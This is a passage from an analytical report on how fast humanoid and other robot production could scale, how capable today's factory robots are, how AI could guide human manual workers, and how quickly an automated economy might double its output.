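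Production of other robots could grow faster in absolute numbers. Denain and Rivière's central guess for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. For drones, they think 100 to 200 million is achievable, since Ukrainian workshops expanded production without waiting for large factories.

### Does China's output in 2026 change the estimate?

Humanoid production is slightly ahead of Epoch's scenario, in which it reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipments worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, or about 64,000 a year. Production would have to double every ten months to reach 200,000 on time. It seems to be doubling roughly every eight months, because the third quarter was about 45 percent above the quarterly average for the first half. At that pace, the world would reach 200,000 a year about three months early and be making about 250,000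 a year by the end of 2027.

If China's industry ministry is right and the country makes 100,000 robots in 2026, the lead is larger. With a doubling every nine months, production would reach about 400,000 a year by the end of 2027, twice Epoch's figure, and later milestones would come nine months sooner.

A worked example shows what a doubling is worth. Going from 100,000 humanoids a year to 10 million is a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings. Suppose production reaches 100,000 a year at the end of 2026:

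| Doubling time | Time to reach 10 million a year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 years | spring 2030 |
| 9 months | 5 years | end of 2031 |
| 12 months | 6.6 years | summer 2033 |

Starting from 50,000 instead adds one doubling, so 6 to 12 months.

The head start probably moves Epoch's range for 2030 even less than this suggests, because the range depends mostly on reducers and new factories. If the world were making 400,000 humanoids a year before the shock, production would already be close to the limit set by reducer supply. The head start would help mainly because larger orders in 2026 and 2027 would give suppliers a reason to expand early.

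### Could car plants make a billion robots a year?

A far higher estimate comes from Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay of January 2025. Todd thinks that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years. The calculation is about weight:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year.
2. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg in total.
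3. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight of product would be about 1.7 billion robots.
4. If conversion is only 50 percent efficient, that leaves about 840 million, or roughly a billion.

Todd expects the demand to exist because robots would become cheap. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20 percent, as happened with solar power, a thousandfold increase would reduce the price of a humanoid from about $100,000 to $10,000. A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance and electricity.

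But weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. On Epoch's parts list, a billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers and four billion cycloidal reducers, in each case 2,000 times current world output. In place of each car, the plants would have to make 11 robots, which together contain over 240 precision reducers.

An estimate based on floor space is similar. By Epoch's figures, factories produce about 0.1 cars or 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, so a converted car plant would make roughly one robot for every car it used to make. Converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's estimate. Factories designed for robots might produce more per square foot, but probably not the 12 times more needed to match that estimate.

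One reader replied to Todd that the estimate should be lower because a robot has many more motors and joints than a car, and that people would still want cars. Todd answered that half the car plants could still make half a billion robots, and that the estimate was only meant to be accurate to within a factor of ten. That is a fair reply about cars, but the reducer gap is much bigger than a factor of ten.

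One reader estimated that during wartime conversion, American production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold over a year or two and then roughly doubled each year. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years would require tenfold growth every year, and Todd agreed that wartime production never sustained that rate. Even starting from 100,000, production would have to multiply by 6.3 each year for five years, which is faster than the growth in any of Epoch's six cases.

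A better argument for conversion is that car makers already have suppliers that can handle huge volumes. Zhang Guibing, who runs the robot business at the Chinese car maker Chery, told Tao and Zhang that about 70 percent of car-making capabilities carry over to robots, mainly in the supply chain. He has an interest in saying so, but cars and robots both use motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Conversion would therefore help with almost everything except reducers, the part most likely to run out. Car suppliers also cut many gears, including planetary gears for automatic gearboxes. If they could hold the finer tolerances that robots need, reducer production might grow faster than Epoch expects.

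If makers couldn't use car factories and production only doubled every year, Todd estimates that it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots to a billion.

### Robots and AI in the factory

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the whole expansion. They mostly leave out robots building robots and don't model superintelligent AI directing the work, though both would make production grow faster. These are large omissions for anyone interested in growth after AGI, because the industrial explosion that Forethought describes depends on robots building robots.

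Robot labour probably wouldn't help much at first. Epoch estimates that making ten million humanoids a year takes at most 120,000 factory staff. China has about 122 million manufacturing workers. The estimate excludes the people who make the parts, but there are plenty of workers for that too. Todd also doubts that robot workers would make a big difference early on, and expects them to matter more once companies struggle to hire enough people.

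AI could help sooner by designing joints that need fewer reducers, finding faults on new production lines and planning the construction of many factories at once. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in history. One reader went further and guessed that production could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence.

These are guesses, and nobody has yet worked out which steps would get faster. For reducers, the slow steps include making the machine tools, installing them, and adjusting them until they produce accurate gears every time. AI could make the adjusting much faster, but someone would still have to build the machine tools.

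## Can the robots now being built do industrial work?

Some of the robots now being built can do industrial work, but only in narrow jobs, usually more slowly than a person and with people nearby to sort out problems. Epoch AI's production estimates start when robots can do most manual work, and no humanoid is close to that yet. The value of today's robots depends on whether they fall short because of the AI that controls them, which new software could fix, or because of their hands, motors and batteries, which would mean building new robots.

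### What buyers do with humanoids

According to Counterpoint Research, 13 percent of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 went into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. Another 19 percent serve customers or guide visitors, and most of the rest perform for audiences, help with research or collect training data.

Smart Analytics Global has a very different estimate, with industrial and commercial uses making up over 70 percent of shipments, according to TechRepublic. The disagreement may be mostly about the word "commercial". AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese firms that rent out robots for shows, which could reasonably count as a commercial use. Either way, the 70 percent figure is a poor guide to how many humanoids work in factories.

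Industrial use has grown quickly from almost nothing. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) estimates that about 10 percent of the humanoids built in 2025, or roughly 2,000, went into real-world work, up from dozens in 2024. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85 percent of deployments in 2025.

Many buyers also buy for reasons that have little to do with the robots' work. According to Morgan Stanley figures in Fortune (2026), Chinese orders totalled 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in 2025, and state-owned enterprises placed many of them, for use in power plants, data centres and entertainment. Wang describes most projects at the end of 2025 as small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investments or supply-chain partnerships. The government is still promoting humanoids, and Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face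 their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes an official programme that aims to be able to deploy them by the ten thousand by the end of 2026.

*China's humanoid robot race* (Li, 2026), published in September by the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, found that mass production had outpaced proven demand, and that makers still had to show that their robots could work reliably and cheaply enough to justify the scale of production. Unitree warned investors in its prospectus that large-scale commercial use might fall short of expectations, according to AFP's *China's robots search for workforce breakthrough* (2026).

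### Results from factories

Companies have published results for a few factory jobs. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) reports UBTECH's results, Robotics & Automation News (2026) and TechNode (2026) report Xiaomi's, and Xinhua reports those for Aitu and the G2.

| Robot | Job | Speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH Walker S2 | Stacking boxes, quality control | 30–50 percent of a person's output | Not given |
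| Xiaomi humanoid, in Xiaomi's car plant | Loading self-tapping nuts | One cycle every 76 seconds (March) | 90.2 percent in March, 98 percent in July |
| Aitu sewing robot | Separating pieces of fabric | Not given | 97 percent |
| G2, electronics plant | Not specified | 2,283 tasks in eight hours | No errors |
| G2, car-parts plant | Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | 12.9 seconds at best, against 18 for a worker | Not given |

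The G2 does best, in jobs where one station repeats the same short task all day. Xinhua calls its maker PIABOT Robotics, but the robot is probably AgiBot's G2, which Counterpoint also places on electronics and car-parts lines. Even a perfect shift of 2,283 tasks could still come from a robot that averages about one error in 760 tasks, or three per shift, and companies tend to publicise their good days.

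Xiaomi's robot succeeds 98 percent of the time and its human workers 99 percent, so the robot fails twice as often. If it makes one attempt per cycle and still takes 76 seconds, it fails about once an hour. In March it would have failed every 13 minutes. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that the July update left out the cycle time, the number of parts handled and how autonomously the robot worked. A failure is also more disruptive if the robot can't recover from it, because the line stops until somebody comes, whereas a worker who drops a nut picks up another one.

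Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Aitu's result covers one type of product and one type of fabric, and a robot trained on one material may struggle with another. Even so, Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. A person has to change the hand on UBTECH's robots between tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTECH hopes its robots will reach 80 percent of human performance by 2027.

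In a longer trial, the American company Figure tested and ran its Figure 02 humanoid for about ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, eventually in ten-hour shifts every working day. The robot placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, to within 5 millimetres, and ordinary robot arms then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded in over 1,250 hours of running time.

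At three parts per cycle, that is one cycle every 150 seconds, while the job required one every 84. The robot wasn't necessarily slow, since it may have spent much of the time waiting for the rest of the line. Figure published its targets for accuracy (over 99 percent of cycles per shift) and human interventions (none per shift) but didn't say whether the robot met them.

Two of the most useful numbers are missing. Figure doesn't give the average time between failures, and there seems to be no public estimate of how much factory work humanoids do under teleoperation (remote control by a person). Wang expects most robots to stay semi-autonomous in the near term, with people or fixed rules handling certain tasks. So a humanoid in a factory may not be replacing a whole worker, even when it works as fast as one.

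Humanoids are also often the wrong machine for a new factory. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Are Humanoid Robots about to take over carmaking?*, Mike Wilson of Britain's Manufacturing Technology Centre says they could move parts between stations in existing plants. In a new plant, he would design the work for ordinary robot arms, which cost far less for the same job. He also worries that a two-legged robot falls over when someone presses the emergency stop. This is a serious problem near human workers, but a much smaller one in a factory without them.

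### How robot foundation models learn

A robot foundation model is a large AI model trained to control robots across many tasks. Most current ones are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and put out movements. Developers typically build one in three steps:

1. They start with a model trained on images and text, which can already recognise a cup and understand "put the cup on the shelf".
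2. They train it on recordings of robots at work. At each moment, the model has to predict the movement that the robot made next, given what its cameras saw.
3. They fine-tune it on extra demonstrations of the particular job that a customer wants done.

Some systems use a large, slow model to decide what to do and a small, fast one to control the motors, because gripping and balancing need corrections many times a second. Counterpoint describes a newer approach that adds a world model, which predicts how the scene will change as the robot acts. This should help with long tasks and unfamiliar conditions.

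Recording the training data is the expensive part of teaching robots to work. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but nobody had been recording the joint angles and grip forces of people at work. At a state-funded centre in Liuzhou, southern China, a dozen trainers with headsets and handheld controllers guide humanoids through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters special report, found that a novice might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer 50. Staff said that the centre had no clear path to profit.

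An employee at another training company told AFP that a usable model generally needs tens of thousands of hours of data. Xiaomi used over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings for its model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. A new centre in Cixi, eastern China, expects its 40 robots to provide a total of just over 90 hours of effective training a day. At that rate, the centre would need about three years to match Xiaomi's collection, but with 10,000 robots working at the same pace it would need less than five days.

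The best argument for China's large fleet of humanoids that do no industrial work is that some of them are producing data that later robots will need. But robots that dance or greet shoppers add little of this data, and teleoperated training needs a human operator for every hour. Simulation would need no operators, but McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* says that humanoids need billions of simulated interactions to master narrow tasks and then generalise poorly.

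Xiaomi's model scored 57.6 percent on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, where the previous best was 46.6 percent. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, it scored about 20, up from 13. These are large improvements in a short time, but a robot that fails two household tasks in five isn't ready to work unsupervised. Robots in 2026 can be reliable at one job after months of refinement, as the 98 percent at Xiaomi's nut-loading station shows, but they are only moderately good when they have to do many. Industrial growth would need robots that are reliable at many jobs.

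Progress can still surprise experts. In 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who had spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots, published a list of manipulation tasks that he judged beyond current systems. Within months, the American company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder list, which no robot has completed.

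### How much of the work needs a body?

In July 2026, Binder estimated what work would remain in an economy that only had to build more machines. He began with American input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from the others, and replaced human labour with computer chips and robots. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear, because a growing stock of machines doesn't need waiters, teachers or doctors. The remaining work is mostly in construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry.

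Binder then used O*NET, an American database of occupations, to break the remaining jobs into tasks:

| What the task requires | Share of the labour |
|---|---|
| No body: unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | Just over half |
| Operating a vehicle or machine, such as a crane | 6 percent |
| Looking, measuring or reading instruments | 8 percent |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33 percent |

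Half of the manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Another 32 percent is outdoor or field work such as construction, and 18 percent is maintenance and repair. So manual factory work is only about a sixth of all labour in this economy, and manual maintenance and repair is about 6 percent.

The shares are rough because they seem to count tasks rather than the hours workers spend on them. They would understate manual work if, for example, a welder spends most of the day welding and ten minutes on paperwork. Even so, the estimate implies that robots can expand industry before they match people at everything, and without doing the elderly care and household chores that make general-purpose humanoids so difficult to build.

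### Bodies or control?

Half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that China makes excellent robot hardware but that the robots lack the intelligence for general work. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, said at an industry panel that "the robots' IQ is too low."

Binder's argument for the same view relies on teleoperation. If a person can do a job by operating a robot remotely, the robot's body must be capable of that job, and the robot lacks only the control to do it alone. 1X's NEO humanoid has loaded a dishwasher, fetched a bottle from a fridge and folded laundry while controlled by a remote operator in a headset. Recordings made by researchers to train robots show simple grippers doing a wide range of household and tabletop tasks. For heavy work, factories can already buy arms that lift up to 2,300 kilograms.

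Binder also expects AGI to control the robots. People fly drones, drive vehicles and perform surgery remotely, so an AI that can do essentially all remote work should be able to learn to operate machines too. This follows almost directly from his definition of AGI. But AI may automate research and office work several years before it gets good at real-time control. So far, it has progressed much faster in mathematics than in physical tasks such as doing laundry.

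Even with human trainers controlling the robots, the Liuzhou centre gets at best one usable movement in 50 attempts. This suggests that the robots' bodies, or at least the connection between operator and body, are still poor. But experienced trainers succeed six times as often as novices with the same robots, so control also makes a big difference. "Usable" may also mean clean enough to train a model on, which is a higher standard than getting the noodles into the packet.

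Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, thinks hands are a much deeper problem. Human dexterity relies on touch, and the skin of a hand contains about 17,000 sensors that detect pressure, stretching and vibration. Most robot training data records camera images and joint movements, with little or nothing about touch. Brooks therefore argues that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from this data, however much of it they get. He also argues that no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity. On the mechanical side, McKinsey notes that a human hand can move in 20 to 27 independent ways, while most robot hands have joints that move together.

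Binder accepts that robot hands are far worse than human ones but denies that this matters much for production. People with numbed fingertips are clumsy but can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. People with split-hook prostheses, which are essentially two rigid fingers on a cable, farm, weld and work in construction. A tool mounted directly on a robot arm doesn't need a hand.

The reply is a good argument against the claim that industrial work generally needs human-like hands, but a weaker guide to how fast robots would work. Someone wearing mittens can do most tasks, but slowly, and if robots took three times as long, a factory would need three times as many of them for the same output. The prosthesis example also slightly overstates what people can do without touch, because wearers can feel some of the grip force through the cable. Still, the quick progress on Holson's first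 list suggests that cameras can make up for a lot of missing touch.

Binder thinks a few percent of tasks would be beyond today's robots even with AGI in control. These include handling floppy things, such as the bundles of wires that run through a car, which workers still assemble almost entirely by hand. They also include working by feel where nobody can see, such as reaching a connector behind a panel. Designers could avoid some of this by making new equipment easier for robots to handle, but they can't do much about existing power plants and factories.

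Factory work seems to be limited more by robot control than by hardware. Robot arms are already strong and precise enough, and much of the work still done by hand is picking up parts and putting them in the right place. Hardware matters more in repair work, where there is less room and more need for touch.

### Durability and repair

A teleoperated demonstration shows that a robot can do a job once, but not whether it can keep doing it for 5,000 hours. Figure's main hardware problem at BMW was the robot's forearm, which had to fit three wrist joints, electronics and moving cables into a small, hot space. The company's next model, Figure 03, removes the circuit board and moving cables that caused trouble.

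The 1,250 hours that Figure reports are few, and may be spread over several robots. Todd's estimate that a robot could work for about 40 cents an hour assumed that it would run continuously for three years, or about 26,000 hours. Dust, heat and worn parts all make that harder to achieve. Wang lists poor hardware endurance, immature AI and a lack of data among the main technical obstacles.

Batteries are a smaller problem. McKinsey found that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while factory shifts last eight to twelve. According to MERICS, UBTECH's Walker S2 can swap its own battery, so it can work almost continuously. Other kinds of robot show that makers can build for harsh conditions. *China's robots move from stage to shop floor* (People's Daily, 2026) describes robots that weld at height and remove rust in a Chinese steel-structure plant, and a wheel-legged robot in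 the Tengger Desert with a casing that keeps sand out of its joints.

Lifespan has a large effect on how fast a robot fleet can grow. Suppose a fleet can build one new robot each year for every robot it already has. If each robot lasts ten years, the fleet roughly doubles every year. If each lasts only one year, the new robots replace the old ones and the fleet never grows.

Repairs are among the hardest jobs to automate because every breakdown is different. Binder proposes replacing the whole failed module and repairing it on a workbench, as airlines and data centres already do. This turns a difficult job in a cramped space into a simple swap and ordinary factory work. Until robots can do both, more robots will mean more work for human technicians.

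### What today's robots would be worth

If control is the limit, robots that do little now could become useful very quickly, because a company can copy a better model to every compatible machine at once. The world will probably have 70,000 to 80,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, but most of them would be poorly suited to factory work even with a better model. If a quarter are full-sized, as with AgiBot's shipments in 2025, there will be fewer than 20,000 full-sized humanoids. McKinsey describes Unitree's cheap humanoids as having negligible carrying capacity, which software can't change.

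China's robot arms offer much more potential, since its factories already have more than two million industrial robots. Programming an arm and fitting it into a production line can cost several times as much as the arm itself, so companies mostly use arms for long runs of identical work. An AI that could plan the movements and deal with surprises would make the same arms worth using for many more jobs. However, many arms would need cameras and new grippers, and most are already in use.

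If the robots' bodies are the limit, owners may have to scrap much of the current humanoid fleet. Figure began retiring Figure 02 soon after the BMW trial. But when production doubles every nine months, makers build as many robots in the next nine months as in all the years before. Losing every humanoid on Earth would therefore set the industry back only about nine months, provided that the same factories and suppliers could make the new design.

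Better hands could cause a longer delay than the scrapped robots. Epoch AI thinks they might triple the number of reducers in each humanoid. The same supply of reducers would then be enough for only a third as many robots, and making up the difference would take another 14 months at the same rate of growth.

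## Could people directed by AI do the work until robots can?

People directed by AI could probably do much of the work for a few years, but they seem more likely to double or triple physical output than to achieve the tenfold increase that Forethought suggests. Makers may need years to design and mass-produce better robot hands. Human hands are already capable, so AI could start directing builders, mechanics and factory workers as soon as it can plan and explain the work well enough.

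### How it would work

Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI can watch the work and give advice in real time. Suppose a former accountant has to wire a control cabinet:

1. A camera on the worker's glasses shows the AI the cabinet, the tools and the worker's hands.
2. The AI works out which step comes next and explains it through an earpiece.
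3. It watches the worker do it, and speaks up if a wire is heading for the wrong terminal.
4. If a part is missing, it changes the order of the remaining steps.

AI could also direct whole sites. With data from every worker, it could find wasted steps across a factory, or reschedule crews and deliveries on a building project as soon as one job ran late.

None of this requires better robots, because people can already do the awkward jobs that robots do badly. (A hostile AI could in principle rely on human hands in the same way.)

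Most of the equipment AI would need to direct workers already exists. *Useful AI* (Diaz, 2026) describes safety glasses for AI-assisted work that Viture and Nvidia unveiled in June. *'It can outthink me'* (Hsu, 2026) reports that a GE Appliances plant in Georgia already uses cameras on its assembly lines to look for errors. Phones might be enough for many jobs. In a survey reported by Plumbing & Mechanical, 71 percent of tradespeople said they would use an AI job guide on their phone, while smart glasses came last among the devices they would use. The company behind the survey, Bourne AI, has a commercial interest in the result.

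The software is less ready. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, lists what a useful assistant would have to do: keep its place when something interrupts the job, tell a harmless variation from a real mistake, and find the right version of the site's procedure. In one case from *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark for live AI assistants, a user asked a model to watch the assembly of a toy vehicle and correct any mistakes. The model commented on the alignment in the first second, then stayed silent while the user fitted the excavator arm backwards.

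So far, manual workers mostly seem to use AI to look things up and diagnose faults. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's AI products. Electricians ask for wiring diagrams and car mechanics for engine maps, according to Axios' *Google* (2026). But nearly a third of heavily physical occupations showed no AI use, PPC Land reports.

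### What trials have found

Most research on AI assistance at work concerns desk jobs, as *Beyond the Desk* (2026) points out. The few trials of guidance for manual tasks are small or were done outside industry.

The most encouraging assembly result comes from a puzzle. Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *TanCRAFT*, asked 20 people to build animal shapes from seven tangram pieces, with four minutes for each shape. An overhead camera tracked the pieces, and software predicted about a second ahead where the player was moving each one. If the piece was heading for a part of the animal where it couldn't belong, the system gave a warning. Everyone tried several kinds of feedback:

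| Feedback | Average mistakes | Finished in time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 45 percent | 194 seconds |
| Warning after a mistake | 1.95 | 50 percent | 173 seconds |
| Warning before a mistake | 0.9 | 70 percent | 149 seconds |

People finished about twice as many puzzles per minute of work with early warnings as with no help, even though the warnings were unreliable. In a test on recorded sessions, the system caught 77 percent of mistakes, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

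Experienced workers would probably gain much less, because they already make fewer mistakes. At Xiaomi's nut-loading station, human workers succeed 99 percent of the time, so a perfect warning system could raise their output by only about 1 percent unless it also made them faster.

*A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker result from a more realistic task. Eight people assembled and took apart a pneumatic piston with full, partial or no guidance. Their hand movements were smoother and more efficient with full guidance, but the researchers detected no difference in completion time or failed stages. With only eight participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

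The largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), lasted eight weeks and randomly assigned 153 novices to do hands-on laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6 percent of the others, which is no real difference. Across all tasks, the AI group's success rate was an estimated 1.4 times as high, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing someone do a task can be more useful than reading about it.

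These participants typed questions into a laptop and sometimes uploaded pictures, but they had no real-time guidance as they worked, and the models are now well over a year old. The trial is therefore better evidence about chatbots in 2025 than about AGI with a live camera. Still, the participants probably struggled partly because they lacked manual skill, which takes practice even with better instructions.

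Medicine has better evidence on live guidance. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* reports a trial in which 240 patients each had two heart scans, one by an expert and one by a novice whom software guided in real time. Five cardiologists, who didn't know who had done each scan, found no significant difference in what the scans showed about the heart. The trial had no unguided novices, so it can't show how much the software helped. The review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that in randomised trials, such guidance has made novices faster or improved their images.

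A heart scan is close to an ideal case for AI guidance because the procedure is standard and the image shows at once whether the probe is in the right place. Many factory jobs are like this, but repairing an old machine usually isn't. The trials suggest that AI could quickly make novices useful at narrow tasks, but they don't show that it could make a whole workforce twice as productive.

### Testing the tenfold estimate

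Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate a tenfold rise in physical output by multiplying three gains. More productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from desk jobs to manual ones would double it again. That makes 12, which they round to about 10. They say they are uncertain how large these gains would be.

The doubling from more productive workers is based on studies of output within firms, which find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. To double output, AI would have to bring everyone up to the top of that range. This might be possible where skill sets the pace, as in welding or repair, but on an assembly line a faster worker has to wait for the next car. Current gains are also small. ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a research brief from the UN's labour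 agency, finds that workers across several countries report saving a few percent of their hours with generative AI. AGI should do better, and the tangram players worked about 1.3 times as fast with early warnings, so an increase in output to 1.3 to 2 times the current level seems reasonable.

The threefold gain from better-run firms looks much too high. Forethought bases it on top firms being about three times as productive as the average. Binder's study of growth after AGI uses American data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50 percent more per unit of input than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from management, research, computing and workers' education, which AGI could plausibly replace. The rest reflects prices, location and measurement error. Closing a third of a 50 percent gap would raise output by about 15 percent.

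The two estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. Output per worker can vary a lot between firms because some have better machines, which good advice can't supply. Forethought's estimate also involves some double counting, since top firms are productive partly because they have good workers. On the other hand, Binder's figure only counts the gain from bringing plants closer to today's best, and AGI might find ways of running a factory that no manager has tried.

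Reorganising a factory can also make it less productive at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to study manufacturers that adopted industrial AI. Productivity initially fell as half-finished goods piled up and firms bought robots and shed workers. Early adopters that got through the dip later grew faster on average, and young firms coped better than old ones. AGI could presumably plan the change better, but a few months of lower productivity would matter in a stage that might last only a few years.

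The third factor, a doubling of the number of manual workers, is plausible. If AGI does most desk work, many office workers will need something else to do. But twice as many people sharing the same machines won't usually make twice as much. In a standard economic model, multiplying labour by some factor multiplies output by that factor raised to the power of labour's share of income. If that share is between a half and two-thirds, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 1.4 to 1.6. The same limit applies when each worker becomes more productive.

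| Factor | Forethought | With the same machines |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.1–1.6 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.15 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Together | 12, rounded to 10 | 1.9–2.9 |

The right-hand column could be too low. A factory that runs one shift a day could nearly double its output by hiring a second, although steelworks and chip plants already run day and night. The limit would also loosen as workers built more machines. But the column could instead be too high, because it assumes that former office workers quickly become as good as existing manual workers, which the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt.

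Even doubling physical output would be extraordinary, since an economy growing 3 percent a year takes 23 years to do it. The most important industries could grow much faster than the economy as a whole by drawing workers from other industries. People directed by AI would probably be most useful for building power lines, mines and factories, and for repairing machines.

### China's factory workforce

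China has a far larger industrial workforce than the United States. Its industrial companies employed 114.3 million people at the end of 2023, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024). American manufacturers employed 12.6 million in November 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Manufacturing (MANEMP)* (2026). The bureau reports that they added only about 55,000 jobs between April and September 2026.

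The Chinese figure includes mining and utilities, while the American one doesn't. Including them would probably raise the American figure by about a tenth, so China has eight or nine times as many industrial workers as the United States. Robot density implies that China has 122 million manufacturing workers, a little more than the census figure, possibly because the census count covers only incorporated businesses.

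Over the next few years, AI guidance for human workers could add far more labour than new humanoids. If it made China's industrial workers 10 percent more productive, the gain would equal 11 million extra workers, nearly as many as American manufacturers employ. By comparison, 100,000 humanoids would replace at most about 300,000 workers.

The United States could increase its industrial workforce by a larger proportion than China could. Doubling it would take 12.6 million more people, while China would need another 114 million. The American recruits would mostly have to come from other jobs, since unemployment was only 4.1 percent in October, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Even after doubling its workforce, the United States would have less than a quarter of the industrial workers that China has now.

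The value of Chinese workers' experience depends on how well AI can replace it. If AI instructions through an earpiece can turn an accountant into a competent machinist in a week, experience loses much of its value, and the number of willing people matters more. The heart scans suggest this could happen for narrow, standard tasks. But Holmes (2026) argues in *AI manufacturing must start with workers* that a searchable manual can't preserve everything an experienced worker knows. Somebody still has to judge whether an old maintenance record fits the machine's present condition. Experienced workers would probably stay valuable for longer in repair and in starting up new production lines.

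Experienced workers could also help train the robots that replace them. If 1 percent of China's industrial workers wore cameras for an eight-hour shift, they would record about nine million hours of work a day, about 90 times as much as Xiaomi used for its robot model. Video of human hands is less useful than recordings from robots, because it doesn't capture grip force or match a robot's joints. But it would cover a wide range of factory jobs, including workers' mistakes and how they fix them.

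China's ageing population does little to weaken this advantage in the short run. Its working-age population is shrinking by roughly 1 percent a year, but industrial employment fell by only 0.8 percent in total between 2018 and 2023, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. Even if the industrial workforce shrank by 1 percent a year, a modest productivity gain from AI guidance could offset the loss of about 5 percent over five years. The decline would matter much more if good robots took 20 years to arrive.

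### Training, consent and law

Forethought thinks AI-directed labour could in principle spread quickly, but that human adaptability and regulation would affect the pace. Similar attempts using industrial augmented reality have gone slowly. *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale* (Alagusundaram, 2026) attributes this less to the headsets than to the difficulty of recognising equipment, connecting to live machine data and making the system work across many kinds of machine. More capable AI should help with all of these, especially recognising equipment, but somebody would still have to connect the older machines.

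Workers may also resent the AI system and switch it off, work slowly or ignore its advice. Harvard Business Review's *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers Not for Them* (2026) describes an unpublished study in which 85 frontline workers in Australia, Britain and the United States kept video diaries for seven weeks. Many distrusted both the new tools and the companies introducing them, and more than three-quarters were dissatisfied with their training. Workers have good reason to object to a camera recording their every movement, particularly if the recordings will be used to train their replacements.

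If manual workers were still scarce after AGI, employers would have a strong reason to raise their wages. Higher pay would persuade some displaced office workers to take manual jobs, since they would have few better options.

Legal barriers are harder to overcome with money. Electricians and crane operators often need licences, which an office worker guided by AI through an earpiece wouldn't have, and the European Union's AI Act treats many systems for monitoring workers as high-risk. Governments could relax such rules in an emergency or a race with a rival. China's government, which already promotes humanoids and faces no independent trade unions, could probably impose AI guidance on its factories faster than most Western governments.

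## Would the supply of robots limit growth in an automated economy?

A shortage of robots could slow growth for the first few years, but probably not for long after that. Once robots can do the work, building them takes only a small part of an economy's output. Power stations, machinery, metals and buildings take far more, so they determine how fast the economy grows. In the most detailed model of an automated economy, making robots and computing free would shorten the doubling time by only about a month.

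All the estimates below assume robots that can do nearly all physical work, which today's robots can't.

### Two quick estimates

Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar use two different methods to estimate that automated industry could double in about a year.

One is to compare what factories make with what they cost. A $1 billion factory that turned out $1 billion of new factories every year would double in a year. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about 2.1 years to make as much capital again. (Forethought gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same either way.)

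That calculation leaves out compounding and wear. If new machines immediately started making more machines, doubling would take about 1.4 years. If a tenth of all machines also wore out each year, it would take about 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of robot labour and factory construction time to slow growth, but they think round-the-clock work would roughly offset both. They also think AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. This is the weakest step, since American data suggest that better management would raise the average plant's output by only about 15 percent. Without the speedup from AI management, their estimate is closer to two years.

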